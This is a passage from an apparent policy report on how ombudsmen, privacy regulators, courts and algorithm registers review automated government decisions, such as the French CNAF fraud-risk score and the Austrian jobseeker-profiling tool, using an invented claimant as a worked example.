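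These rules prevent a learned model from making the final decision alone. They would also make it hard to use something like the Australian tool, because someone would have to show that assessing an older person's care needs involves no individual judgement. The change took about three and a half years, and the Ombudsman was not its only cause, since members of parliament had raised constitutional concerns about automation in other areas too.

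Both recommendations called for new legislation, but the Finnish government had a strong reason to act. Its tax administration depended on automation, and a new law would let it keep using it on a secure legal basis. In Australia, the Ombudsman was asking the government to give up some of its control over how much money each person receives.

### Working before the complaints arrive

Some ombudsmen have tried to influence software before it harms anyone. In 2021 the New South Wales Ombudsman published a report on automated decisions, prompted by complaints about a single system. The state's revenue office had used software to order banks to take unpaid fines from people's accounts, and some orders had emptied the accounts. The Ombudsman obtained a legal opinion that the original process was unlawful because the law required an official to make the decision. He then used the case to explain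 the legal risks of automation to every other agency.

The office later surveyed agencies about their systems so that it could advise them. The survey counted 275 automated decision systems in the state in 2023, 198 in state government and 77 in councils, including some that agencies were still planning. Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines* (2025) mistakenly reports 275 as the number of public bodies using such systems, but a single agency could report several. The true number of systems is probably higher, because the survey depended on agencies recognising and reporting their own.

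In Canada, a joint report published in June 2021 by the ombudsman and privacy offices of British Columbia and Yukon recommended that governments tell people when software helps decide their case, and assess a system's effects on fairness and privacy before using it. Ombudsmen and privacy commissions usually examine fairness and privacy separately. A joint assessment could have been useful for the Australian aged care tool, where the data might be accurate and the funding level still unfair.

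The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide on automated decisions, revised in 2025, tells agencies to work out whether a decision involves judgement or discretion and to get legal advice on whether they may automate it. It also tells them to test the rules, inform people that the agency is using software, and name a position, such as the head of the department, that is ultimately responsible for decisions made without human judgement. Staff from the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department helped with the revision.

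In the same year, the aged care tool's funding decisions became final. According to Anderson's findings, the department had misunderstood its legal framework and relied on trials of earlier versions of the tool, and the guide's advice should have prevented both errors. A guide costs little to produce and can reach an agency early, but the health department could disregard this one for a year without consequence. A guide probably helps most where officials want to follow the law but do not know how.

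### How often agencies comply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak* covers 75 recommendations from investigations of 11 agencies in one period. Agencies accepted 69 (92 per cent), accepted two in principle and three in part, and rejected one. The office's earlier report, *Did they do what they said they would* (2022), found that agencies had fully or partly carried out 92 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted. If both rates applied to the same 100 recommendations, agencies would accept 92 and at least partly carry out about 85.

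That is impressive for an office that cannot give orders, but there are good reasons not to read it as an 85 per cent success rate:

- The office is counting the results of its own work, and it combines full and partial implementation in one figure.
- The 75 recommendations do not include those from investigations of individual complaints.
- Every recommendation counts equally. If a department accepted nine recommendations about leaflets and training but refused to let assessors override an algorithm, it would score 90 per cent.
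- Agencies see a draft before publication, so an ombudsman who wants agreement can be tempted to recommend only what an agency will accept.

Robodebt shows the limits of an ombudsman's investigation most clearly. The department could have carried out every recommendation in the Ombudsman's 2017 report and still sent out false debts, because none required it to stop averaging income.

What the Ombudsman finds seems to matter more than the overall rate. The employment department accepted every recommendation in the first jobseeker report, which found the cancellations unlawful. Refusing would have meant defending a breach of the law, and people who had lost payments could have used the report in a tribunal or court. In the aged care case, Anderson found that the department had acted unreasonably while mostly applying the existing rules, and the change he wanted had a cost. A department can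 tolerate such a finding if its minister supports the policy.

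## How do privacy commissions police automated decisions today?

Unlike an ombudsman, a European privacy commission can order an agency to stop using its software. It can also enforce a rule written specifically for automated decisions. The rule covers decisions made by software alone, so most disputes over it are about whether the official who signed off on the result really decided anything.

### From the French law to Article 22

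The European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended to all member states a rule like France's 1978 ban on decisions based solely on a computer profile. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing of their "personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or conduct. Regulators and courts seldom applied it.

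The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Unlike the older rules, it does not require a profile, so it can also cover a fixed formula. For example, it would apply to the program that stopped the benefit of Moira Kemp, the invented claimant whose late wages the agency counted in the wrong month. The program did not assess her behaviour, but it ended her payment without an official's involvement.

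Organisations may make such decisions if they need to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

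Government agencies mostly rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. French law, for example, lets software make individual administrative decisions if the agency follows the rules on disclosing algorithms and handling appeals, and if the software uses no sensitive data. When a benefits agency is covered by a law like this, Article 22 mainly governs how it automates decisions and seldom prevents it from automating them.

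### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted each factor. The applicant complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who declined to act. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

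SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how the score worked. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

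The ruling matters for governments because one agency, or a contractor, often produces a score that another agency acts on. An official's final signature no longer keeps the score outside the rule. But it is unclear how heavily the official must rely on the score for the rule to apply. De Cooman says the ruling covers a lender that relies "(almost) exclusively" on the score, which sounds stricter than drawing on it strongly. A caseworker who follows a score in 99 per cent of cases would meet either test, while one who follows it in 70 per cent might meet only the looser one.

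In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how organisations must explain automated decisions to the people affected. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the privacy commission or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

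This kind of explanation would suit Moira well. If the agency had to tell her that she would have kept her benefit had her employer paid the missing wages on time, she would see the mistake at once. Explaining a machine-learning model with dozens of variables is harder, because many changes could reverse the result and the agency chooses which ones to mention.

### Austria bans a score and Sweden closes a case

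Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed a tool that used past labour market data to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. The tool sorted them into high, medium and low groups, and the service planned to concentrate costly help such as training on the middle group. Being a woman or having a disability lowered a person's score. The Austrian privacy commission banned the tool in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. The commission found that the law did not properly authorise the profiling, and it doubted that caseworkers would do more than adopt its results.

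A federal administrative court cancelled the ban that December, reasoning that caseworkers made the final decisions. Three years later, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court overturned that judgment and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the score determined what caseworkers did in practice. The commission had acted before the tool could affect jobseekers nationwide, which the other bodies in this history rarely managed, but the courts took more than three years to decide which facts they needed to establish.

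Sweden's case ended sooner and settled fewer questions. The social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to select claims for fraud checks, including claims by parents who had stayed home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of people the model had selected. The analysis found that the model wrongly selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency disputed the criticism.

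The Swedish privacy commission opened an inspection of the agency's model in June 2025. The agency took the model out of use during the inspection, and in November the commission closed the case because the risk had ended. It never decided whether the model had been lawful, so other agencies with similar models have no ruling to follow, and people the model wrongly selected have no finding to rely on. Australia's benefits agency had avoided rulings on Robodebt in a similar way, by cancelling the debts of people who sued.

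### The French family benefits score

The most important case still open is in France. Amnesty International (2024) published an English version of the court application, which describes how the national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores everyone who receives its benefits. Those benefits reach 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children. Each month a machine-learning model gives each file a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the fund has overpaid. Local offices then list the high-scoring files for their inspectors.

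The scoring falls heavily on poor households. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* gives the fund's own figures for 2024. People on the minimum income benefit, the RSA, were 13 per cent of claimants but accounted for 51 per cent of the checks that the score triggered. Single-parent families were 16 per cent of claimants and accounted for 49 per cent. These figures mean that an RSA recipient was about seven times as likely as other claimants to be checked this way, and a single parent about five times as likely.

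The fund has a reasonable explanation for part of this. The RSA depends on income that people declare every quarter, so there are more chances for mistakes. But frequent declarations can also lead to underpayments, which the model was not built to find. The fund itself describes the target as overpayments of more than €600 that lasted more than six months, according to the *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 court brief from La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights association leading the challenge. As with the Dutch model, only random checks could show how much of the difference is real.

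In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon its scoring algorithm. By January 2026, 25 organisations had joined the case, according to EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The privacy commission, the CNIL, did not bring the case. It had authorised the system in 2010, under prior-permission rules that the GDPR later abolished. The claimants point out that the authorisation has had no legal force since those rules ended, and that the system and its purpose have changed.

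Their argument under Article 22 follows the SCHUFA ruling. They say that calculating the score is the decision, that a computer does it alone, and that the score strongly influences who faces a check. The fund replies that inspectors choose whom to check and that they leave many high-scoring people alone. It gave the court a table of how many people in each band it had not checked. The claimants' brief turns those figures round:

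| Risk score | Share of people checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

The table offers some support to both sides, because the chance of a check rises with the score, but 37 per cent of the people in the top band were not checked. The reason matters. If inspectors looked at those files and saw no need for a check, people were making real decisions, but if they ran out of time, the score determined the order of the queue. The claimants also object that the table combines different kinds of check and offices with different thresholds, which could hide a stronger link between score and checks.

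The two sides also disagree about whether a check affects people significantly. The fund says a check only requires them to answer an inspector's questions. The claimants reply that an inspector can come to the home, examine documents, question neighbours and count the toothbrushes. France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, supported the claimants on this point in October 2025 and described checks as intrusive and stigmatising. She also concluded that the fund had not shown the score was free of indirect discrimination.

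If Article 22 does apply, the fund could still try to use the French exception for administrative decisions. The claimants say the exception does not cover the score, because the score is a "decision" in the broad European sense but not an "administrative decision" in French law. They also argue that the score uses health data, because receiving the disability allowance reveals a disability, and the exception excludes sensitive data. If the court accepts the first argument, an agency could let software refuse a benefit, with the right safeguards, but would need separate authority to let software choose whom to investigate. That would be odd, although the person can at least appeal against a refusal.

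The fund replaced the model in January 2026 and published the new code. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that the new model leaves out nationality, sex and exact address, and no longer uses the disability allowance because it did not predict overpayments well enough. Receiving the RSA still raises the score. The fund has not published the training data. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*, the score accounts for less than 1 per cent of the fund's 31.5 million checks a year. That could still be nearly 315,000 checks, and the claimants say most checks of this kind are home visits.

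CNAF now fills in income declarations for claimants. According to the minutes of its ethics committee, it found that households that had lowered the pre-filled figure by at least €150 in two or more declarations were 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the model is meant to identify. CNAF says that most such corrections are wrong. But if the new model uses this signal, someone who corrects a real mistake twice could be inspected as a result.

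Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) says that the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (July 2026) mentions no judgment, but reports that the national employment agency was testing a similar model, trained on 60,000 past checks, to choose which jobseekers to investigate. So a second agency has been building a scoring system before the court has decided whether the first is legal.

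### What counts as a human decision?

Article 22 assumes that involving a person in a decision protects the people it affects. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He compared 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. Most of the research suggested that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents call for. He argued that oversight rules therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. He proposed that before using a system, an agency should have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

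Practice in employment offices gives his view some support. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories of support, job-centre staff changed fewer than one in 100 results, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group that has since joined the French case. In France, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found in a study commissioned by CNAF that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a file was selected and steered their enquiries accordingly. One member of staff told him that inspectors felt there must be something to find.

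Later experiments have had less uniform results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one of them, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, though that effect may fade.

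A larger 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre casts more doubt on human oversight. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Experiments cannot reproduce the pressures of a benefits office, but these results count against any rule that treats an official's presence as a safeguard in itself.

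Regulators have tried to close the gap by defining what the official must do. The European guidelines on Article 22 require oversight that is more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Governance Institute of Australia (2026) recommends part of these guidelines as a model. In 2025 the Dutch privacy commission drafted guidance warning that time pressure and badly designed screens can make a review meaningless. An official who has to clear 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each.

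A commission can easily check on paper whether officials have the authority and time to reject the software's recommendations. It is harder to establish whether they catch errors, and the number of results they change is a poor measure. If they reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, the software might be right 99 per cent of the time, or the officials might not be looking. An agency could test this by adding 50 files with deliberately wrong recommendations. Officials who caught 45 would be supervising the software, but if they caught only five, a commission would have good grounds for treating the decisions as solely automated.

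### Britain relaxes the rule and Australia asks for disclosure

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, though the old restrictions remain for sensitive data. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations on what that means, with Parliament's approval.

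This changes less for the state than for companies, because British agencies could already automate decisions when a law authorised it. Disability benefits depend on health data, so the stricter rule still protects those claimants. The change matters more where an agency has a general power to make decisions but no law mentions automation. Its claimants now depend on safeguards that work only if they use them, and most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it. The government can also define what counts as meaningful human involvement, although it runs many of the systems concerned.

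Australian privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22. From 10 December 2026, however, government agencies and larger companies must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the program must be a key factor in the decision and be directly connected with it. The policy must list the kinds of information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone and the kinds they help to make.

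| | EU: Article 22 | Britain: 2025 Act | Australia: disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover software that advises an official? | Only if the official relies on it heavily | Only if the official's involvement is not meaningful | Yes, if the software is a key factor |
| Can it stop a system? | Yes, unless an exception applies | Mainly if the system uses sensitive data | No |
| Can the affected person ask for a human to step in? | Yes, under most exceptions | Yes | Not under this duty |

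The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, published its guidance on 30 September. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that the guidance covers ordinary rule-based programs as well as AI, with examples including access to government benefits, housing assistance and disability services. The OAIC expects the duty to cover most machine-learning models that contribute to significant decisions, unless people extensively oversee and control their output. This exception recreates part of the European problem, because an agency that overestimates its officials' supervision can leave a system out of its policy, and outsiders would have no reason to ask about it.

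Before the guidance came out, the Governance Institute of Australia wanted to narrow the duty to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously or on behalf of humans". That wording would have been easier for businesses to apply, but read strictly, it could have excluded Robodebt, whose software only averaged wages. The broad definition is better because the faults that did the most harm in Australia were in simple programs.

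Disclosure in a privacy policy is still a weak remedy. A benefits agency could truthfully write that it uses tax records to help calculate debts without mentioning averaging. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the OAIC wants policies in plain language that help people ask for more information and challenge decisions. Its guidance is not strictly binding, but breaching the disclosure duty can lead to civil penalties. France goes further in one respect. As Forteza reminded the health minister in *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a 2016 law requires agencies to tell each person when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them. Moira would be much more likely to read a notice attached to the decision about her than a privacy policy.

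Australian agencies also have a poor record with an older disclosure duty. Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the 1982 Act already required them to publish information about their decision-making powers. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions, and it reported the results in January 2026. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they did so. For 17 agencies (74 per cent), public information did not show that they used automation. None had published a policy on it. MLex's *43% of Australian government agencies don't mention automated decision-making* (2026) counts only the ten agencies that did not mention the subject at all in the material they publish under the Act.

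Some of the 17 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the power to automate decisions may not be using it. They could have said so, and the OAIC recommended that all agencies publish whether they use automation. The new duty carries penalties, but the OAIC will have to find the systems that agencies leave out, which it cannot do by searching their websites.

### Lawful data and the wrong rule

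Privacy law works best against faults in the data or in the way a system profiles people, such as the use of nationality that led to the Dutch fines. It helps much less when the software applies the wrong rule to the right data. Moira's agency could have a statute that authorises automation, assess the risks carefully, keep accurate wage records and tell her how the program works, and still count her April payment in the wrong month.

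Adding an official would not necessarily help her either. If the official follows the agency's misreading of the statute, he will see $1,600 in April in the record and confirm that her benefit should stop. His review would still be meaningful by any regulator's test, since he has the time, training and authority to change the result. Robodebt's managers added a manual step in 2017 but kept averaging income.

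A commission could argue that the misreading makes the processing unlawful. An agency may use personal data only for a task the law gives it, and no law requires Moira's agency to stop her benefit because she was paid late. The argument has some force, because the Austrian commission examined whether the employment service's legislation authorised its score. But the commission would then have to interpret benefit law, which is normally the tribunal's job. The Dutch commission left the "all or nothing" repayment rule to the courts. Similarly, if the French claimants won, the family benefits fund would have to stop using the score to choose whom to check, but a family it picked at random would still owe whatever the fund calculated under its reading of the rules.

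## Can reviewers find out how a decision was made?

To show that an agency applied the wrong rule, a reviewer has to know which rule it applied, and a program records only what its designers chose to record. Andrews (2022), a specialist in digital government, writes in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that many government systems produce results without recording the legal rules and data behind them, so staff have to review the case by hand when someone challenges it. Andrews does not count such systems, but when researchers in France and the Netherlands asked how particular public algorithms worked, they mostly learned very little.

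### What one case record should contain

Moira Kemp is an invented claimant whose benefit stopped because a program counted her late wages in the wrong month. Suppose the agency had kept this record of the decision.

| What the reviewer needs | Entry in Moira's record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wages of $1,600, paid on 28 April, reported by the employer | Did the program have the information the law asks for? |
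| Version of the rule or model | Earnings rule 7.2, in use since 1 February | What was the program doing on that day? |
| Output | Earnings above $1,000, so stop April's benefit | Does the result follow from the inputs and the rule? |
| What the official did | Nothing. The program sent the letter | Did anyone consider her case? |
| Legal basis | Benefits Act, section 12: wages count in the month when a person earned them | Does the rule match the law? |

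A reviewer who compared the payment date with section 12 could find the mistake in a few minutes.

The version number matters if the agency later corrects the program. Suppose the agency introduces rule 7.3 in June, and in August a tribunal asks it to run Moira's file again. The new rule would leave her benefit in place, so the agency could not show why the benefit had stopped. If the record names rule 7.2, the tribunal can ask for that rule, and an ombudsman can ask for a list of everyone it affected.

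The entry about the official can affect which legal protections apply. In Europe, it would help show whether software alone made the decision. If an official confirmed the result, the reviewer would also want to know how long she spent on it, what she looked at and whether she was allowed to disagree.

A tribunal could restore Moira's benefit using only her payslips. The record of how the decision was made is more useful for finding other people the same rule has harmed.

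### Recording more than the model

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that many faults begin with a system's purpose, its designers' assumptions or the way staff use it. They say the inside of the model, which much research on accountable algorithms tries to explain, is therefore often the wrong place to look. They propose "reviewability", which means keeping enough records of the whole process for an outsider to check it.

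English administrative law has long dealt with decision-makers whose minds nobody can inspect. It places no general duty on officials to give reasons, but judges can still check whether an official considered irrelevant information, relied on wrong facts or handed the decision to somebody else. Judges could do much the same for a model by looking at the data its developers chose and the data staff entered.

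Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers the problem the agency wanted to solve, its assessment of the risks and its contracts with suppliers.
- **Model building** covers how developers collected and prepared the data, and how they trained and tested the model.
- **Decision-making** covers how the agency introduced the system, what happened in each case and what followed from the decision.
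- **Investigation** covers audits of the system and what the agency disclosed to outsiders.

Moira's record comes from the decision-making stage, but the mistake probably began in commissioning, when someone wrote a specification that told the programmers to use payment dates. In a real case, the Australian debt scheme Robodebt, even a perfect explanation of how the software averaged people's wages would not have revealed the most damaging document, the 2014 legal advice that averaging might be unlawful.

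Agencies sometimes hide their records, but often they never thought to make any. Cobbe and colleagues call this failure to keep records "unwitting opacity". They also warn against recording everything, because irrelevant files can overwhelm a reviewer and the records can endanger people's privacy. An agency should instead work out who might review each step and what that reviewer would need. It should also record what staff really do, since practice often differs from the manual.

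The proposal is a legal and technical argument and does not include a test in an agency. Its most obvious weakness is that someone has to make agencies keep the records. The paper acknowledges that records achieve little unless a body has the power to act on them.

### What French researchers got when they asked

France gives people unusually strong rights to information about how automated decisions are made. A 2016 law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision, and lets them ask for the rules it followed and the main features of how the agency used it. Under a separate provision, anyone can request the source code of government software as an official document. European data protection law adds a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions.

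In *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) first tested these rights by using them. In 2023 the team, from a university in Créteil, near Paris, chose 14 public and private algorithms, ranging from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six replies dealt with the substance of a request, and five of those were refusals. Only Pôle emploi, then the national employment agency, disclosed anything. It sent the source code of a tool that decides which jobseekers' emails are most urgent.

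The researchers chose the 14 algorithms for variety, so the result does not give a reliable success rate for all requests. But they knew exactly which laws to cite, so an ordinary claimant is unlikely to do better.

The team then collected 163 court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone had relied on the 2016 rule. Of these, 161 concerned social benefits, and most were about demands to repay money. In December 2022, a court in Cergy-Pontoise cancelled a housing benefit debt because the agency had failed to mention an algorithm. This was the only ruling that cancelled a decision for that reason.

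Courts still cancelled about two fifths of the decisions on other grounds, according to the study's list of cases. Judges could often correct a debt without learning how the agency had chosen the file, much as Australian tribunals corrected Robodebts.

The rule about algorithms achieved so little because judges, in their rulings, usually separated the choice of a file from the debt that followed. An algorithm might have picked the claimant, but an inspector then examined the file and decided that the person owed money, so in the judges' view the debt did not rest on the algorithm. That is a reasonable view of how the agency calculated the debt, but it leaves the selection unexamined.

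In 37 rulings, judges added that the notice about an algorithm was only a formality and that a decision without it could still be lawful. In five rulings, judges faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the claimants' complaint was that the agency had not told them about it.

Senators wrote the duty to mention algorithms into the 2016 law against the government's wishes, because people could not ask about software they did not know existed. Two years later they tried to void decisions that lacked the notice, but the final law voided only those that software had made entirely alone.

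One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90 per cent of the cases. He specialises in benefits but had studied internet law, and he told the researchers that his personal interest had brought the rule into benefit disputes. French courts would hardly have considered the question without him, so the 163 rulings do not show how many people an algorithm affected.

### The commission for access to documents

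If a French agency refuses to give someone a document, that person must go to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA) before suing. CADA gives an opinion on whether the refusal is lawful, but the agency can ignore it. If it does, the person can still go to court.

Ducros and colleagues wanted to study all of CADA's opinions on source code, but CADA could not supply a complete set. It had no software that could remove people's names satisfactorily and too few staff to do it by hand. One of the researchers filed a complaint against CADA with CADA itself. In January 2024 it set itself a one-year deadline to release its older opinions, which it missed. The team found only two relevant court rulings on access to source code in the period they studied, so agencies have received very little guidance from judges either.

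A 1978 French law gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing. According to Ducros and colleagues, this right fell almost out of use around 1990, and France's privacy commission, the CNIL, played a major part in that. They found that the CNIL still handles requests about an algorithm's logic very cautiously.

### Secrecy, suppliers and missing versions

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, scores claimants to help its inspectors choose whom to check. When the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net asked for the code, CNAF refused, arguing that publishing it would undermine the fight against fraud. In a December 2022 opinion, CADA decided that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release older ones, according to Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*.

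La Quadrature du Net reports that CNAF first sent it code with almost all the variable names hidden. The association eventually obtained two usable versions, from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, with some criteria still masked. It ran simulations on the code and found that a household's score rose as the household showed more signs of poverty.

CADA's compromise made some sense, because old code is less useful to someone planning a fraud. But it also meant that outsiders could examine a model only after CNAF had replaced it. CNAF was still defending secrecy in court five days after it published the code of its newest model in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' latest brief in their case against the score. The association had asked for the model that CNAF used from 2018 until January 2026, the one the lawsuit originally challenged,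 but had received no answer when it filed the brief. The public could therefore read earlier and later code, but not the code of the disputed model.

The argument that publishing code would help fraudsters has some force when a factor is easy to manipulate, such as the timing of a declaration. It has much less force for factors such as a low income, which people cannot easily change to avoid a check. CNAF's decision to publish the new code suggests that it considers the risk acceptable. In any case, this risk is not a good reason to withhold code from a court or an ombudsman, who could examine it in confidence.

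Suppliers' trade secrets cause a similar problem. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how a program had calculated rent subsidies because an outside company owned the system. Andrews notes that such arrangements can also leave front-line staff unable to explain a decision. The easiest solution is to require the supplier, in its contract, to keep records and open them to inspection, because an agency has much less bargaining power once it depends on the software. Reviewers are in a better position if they can compel contractors to produce records, as Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can.

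Andrews also describes an American case that shows the harm done when no reasons are given. A mother in Connecticut wanted her severely disabled son to move into her rented home, but a company's tenant-screening tool led to an unexplained refusal. The reason turned out to be a shoplifting charge from before his injury, which prosecutors had dropped. He spent a year longer in a nursing home than he needed to.

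Sometimes neither the claimant nor the judge knows that software was involved. CNAF (2026) lists three main ways in which local offices choose files to check, including inconsistencies in the data and the risk score. Someone who receives a debt after a check cannot tell which of these led to it. The agency could solve this by recording the reason for each check, which courts could then consult when a claimant asks.

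### What algorithm registers contain

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an authority uses, and it should at least tell people that a system exists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had withdrawn. The paper concentrates on Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers decide who is entitled to welfare benefits.

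The eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. In workshops, six of them added what they thought was missing to a map of the system and the bodies that supervise it. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the safeguards could fail.

The register entry recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but it did not include the results. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which mentioned legal tests before the launch without describing them and gave no error rate. According to the assessment, errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

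From this, de Troya and colleagues concluded that an ombudsman might be unable to answer a citizen's complaint about how Avola applies the law. They reached this conclusion by reasoning through a scenario, not by observing a complaint that failed. A Dutch municipal ombudsman can demand more than the published documents, but that power would not help much if nobody had written down the tests or counted the errors. Avola applies written rules, so the difficulty in this case did not come from machine learning.

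The ombudsman's staff had little interest in the map. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and that their office cared more about what happened to the citizen. A better register might therefore help campaigners and journalists more than complaint handlers. It can also help the authority, because officials have to find out what software they have before they can fill in the entries.

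Compulsory registers are still uncommon, and their scope varies:

- Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but as a matter of policy, without a statute behind it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.
- Canada requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people.
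- French law requires all but the smallest public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms they use in individual decisions.
- The EU's AI Act includes a duty for public authorities to register high-risk AI systems in a European database. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a system like Avola could be left out.

Agencies decide what to report, so nobody can measure how complete these lists are without an independent count of the systems in use. Britain's small total suggests that many tools were missing. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be* (2026), the director of Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, said that the public was still being kept in the dark and that there were no effective mandatory rules to make these systems respect human rights.

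### No written rule to compare with the law

Better records would solve most of these problems for a program like Moira's, because a lawyer can compare its rule with the statute. In a learned model, the nearest thing to a rule is a list of weights. In a question to the government, a member of France's Assemblée nationale described how an older version of CNAF's score worked. Each variable had a weight between −0.81 and +0.89. The program added up the weights that applied to a household and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

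In a model of this kind, a weight of 0.89 multiplies the odds of an overpayment by e^0.89, or about 2.4. For a household that otherwise had a 10 per cent chance, this one factor would raise it to about 21 per cent. No statute sets the figure at 2.4 rather than 1.5, so a reviewer cannot call the figure a legal mistake in the way that Moira's rule was.

A reviewer can still ask whether the law allows the factor at all. La Quadrature du Net argues that it is direct discrimination if any protected characteristic raises the score. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The association answers that calculating a family's benefits does not disadvantage the family, but using the same information to select it for inspection does. This distinction is strong because a lawful reason for holding data does not automatically justify using it against someone. The Dutch privacy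 commission applied a similar test when it found that the tax authority had no good reason to use nationality in its model.

The test becomes harder with models in which thousands of factors interact, because no factor has a single weight. A reviewer can then change one fact in a file, leave everything else the same and see whether the result changes, but this requires access to the working model as well as its documents. A model can disadvantage a group even when no one can explain it. One director of a local benefits office nonetheless called the score "the opposite of discrimination" because "no one can explain why a file is targeted", according to La Quadrature du Net.

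If a model helps decide what someone is entitled to, Andrews recommends at least checking its results against the written rules. Review tribunals already do this by hand when they work out a claimant's entitlement from scratch.

### Changing models and inconsistent answers

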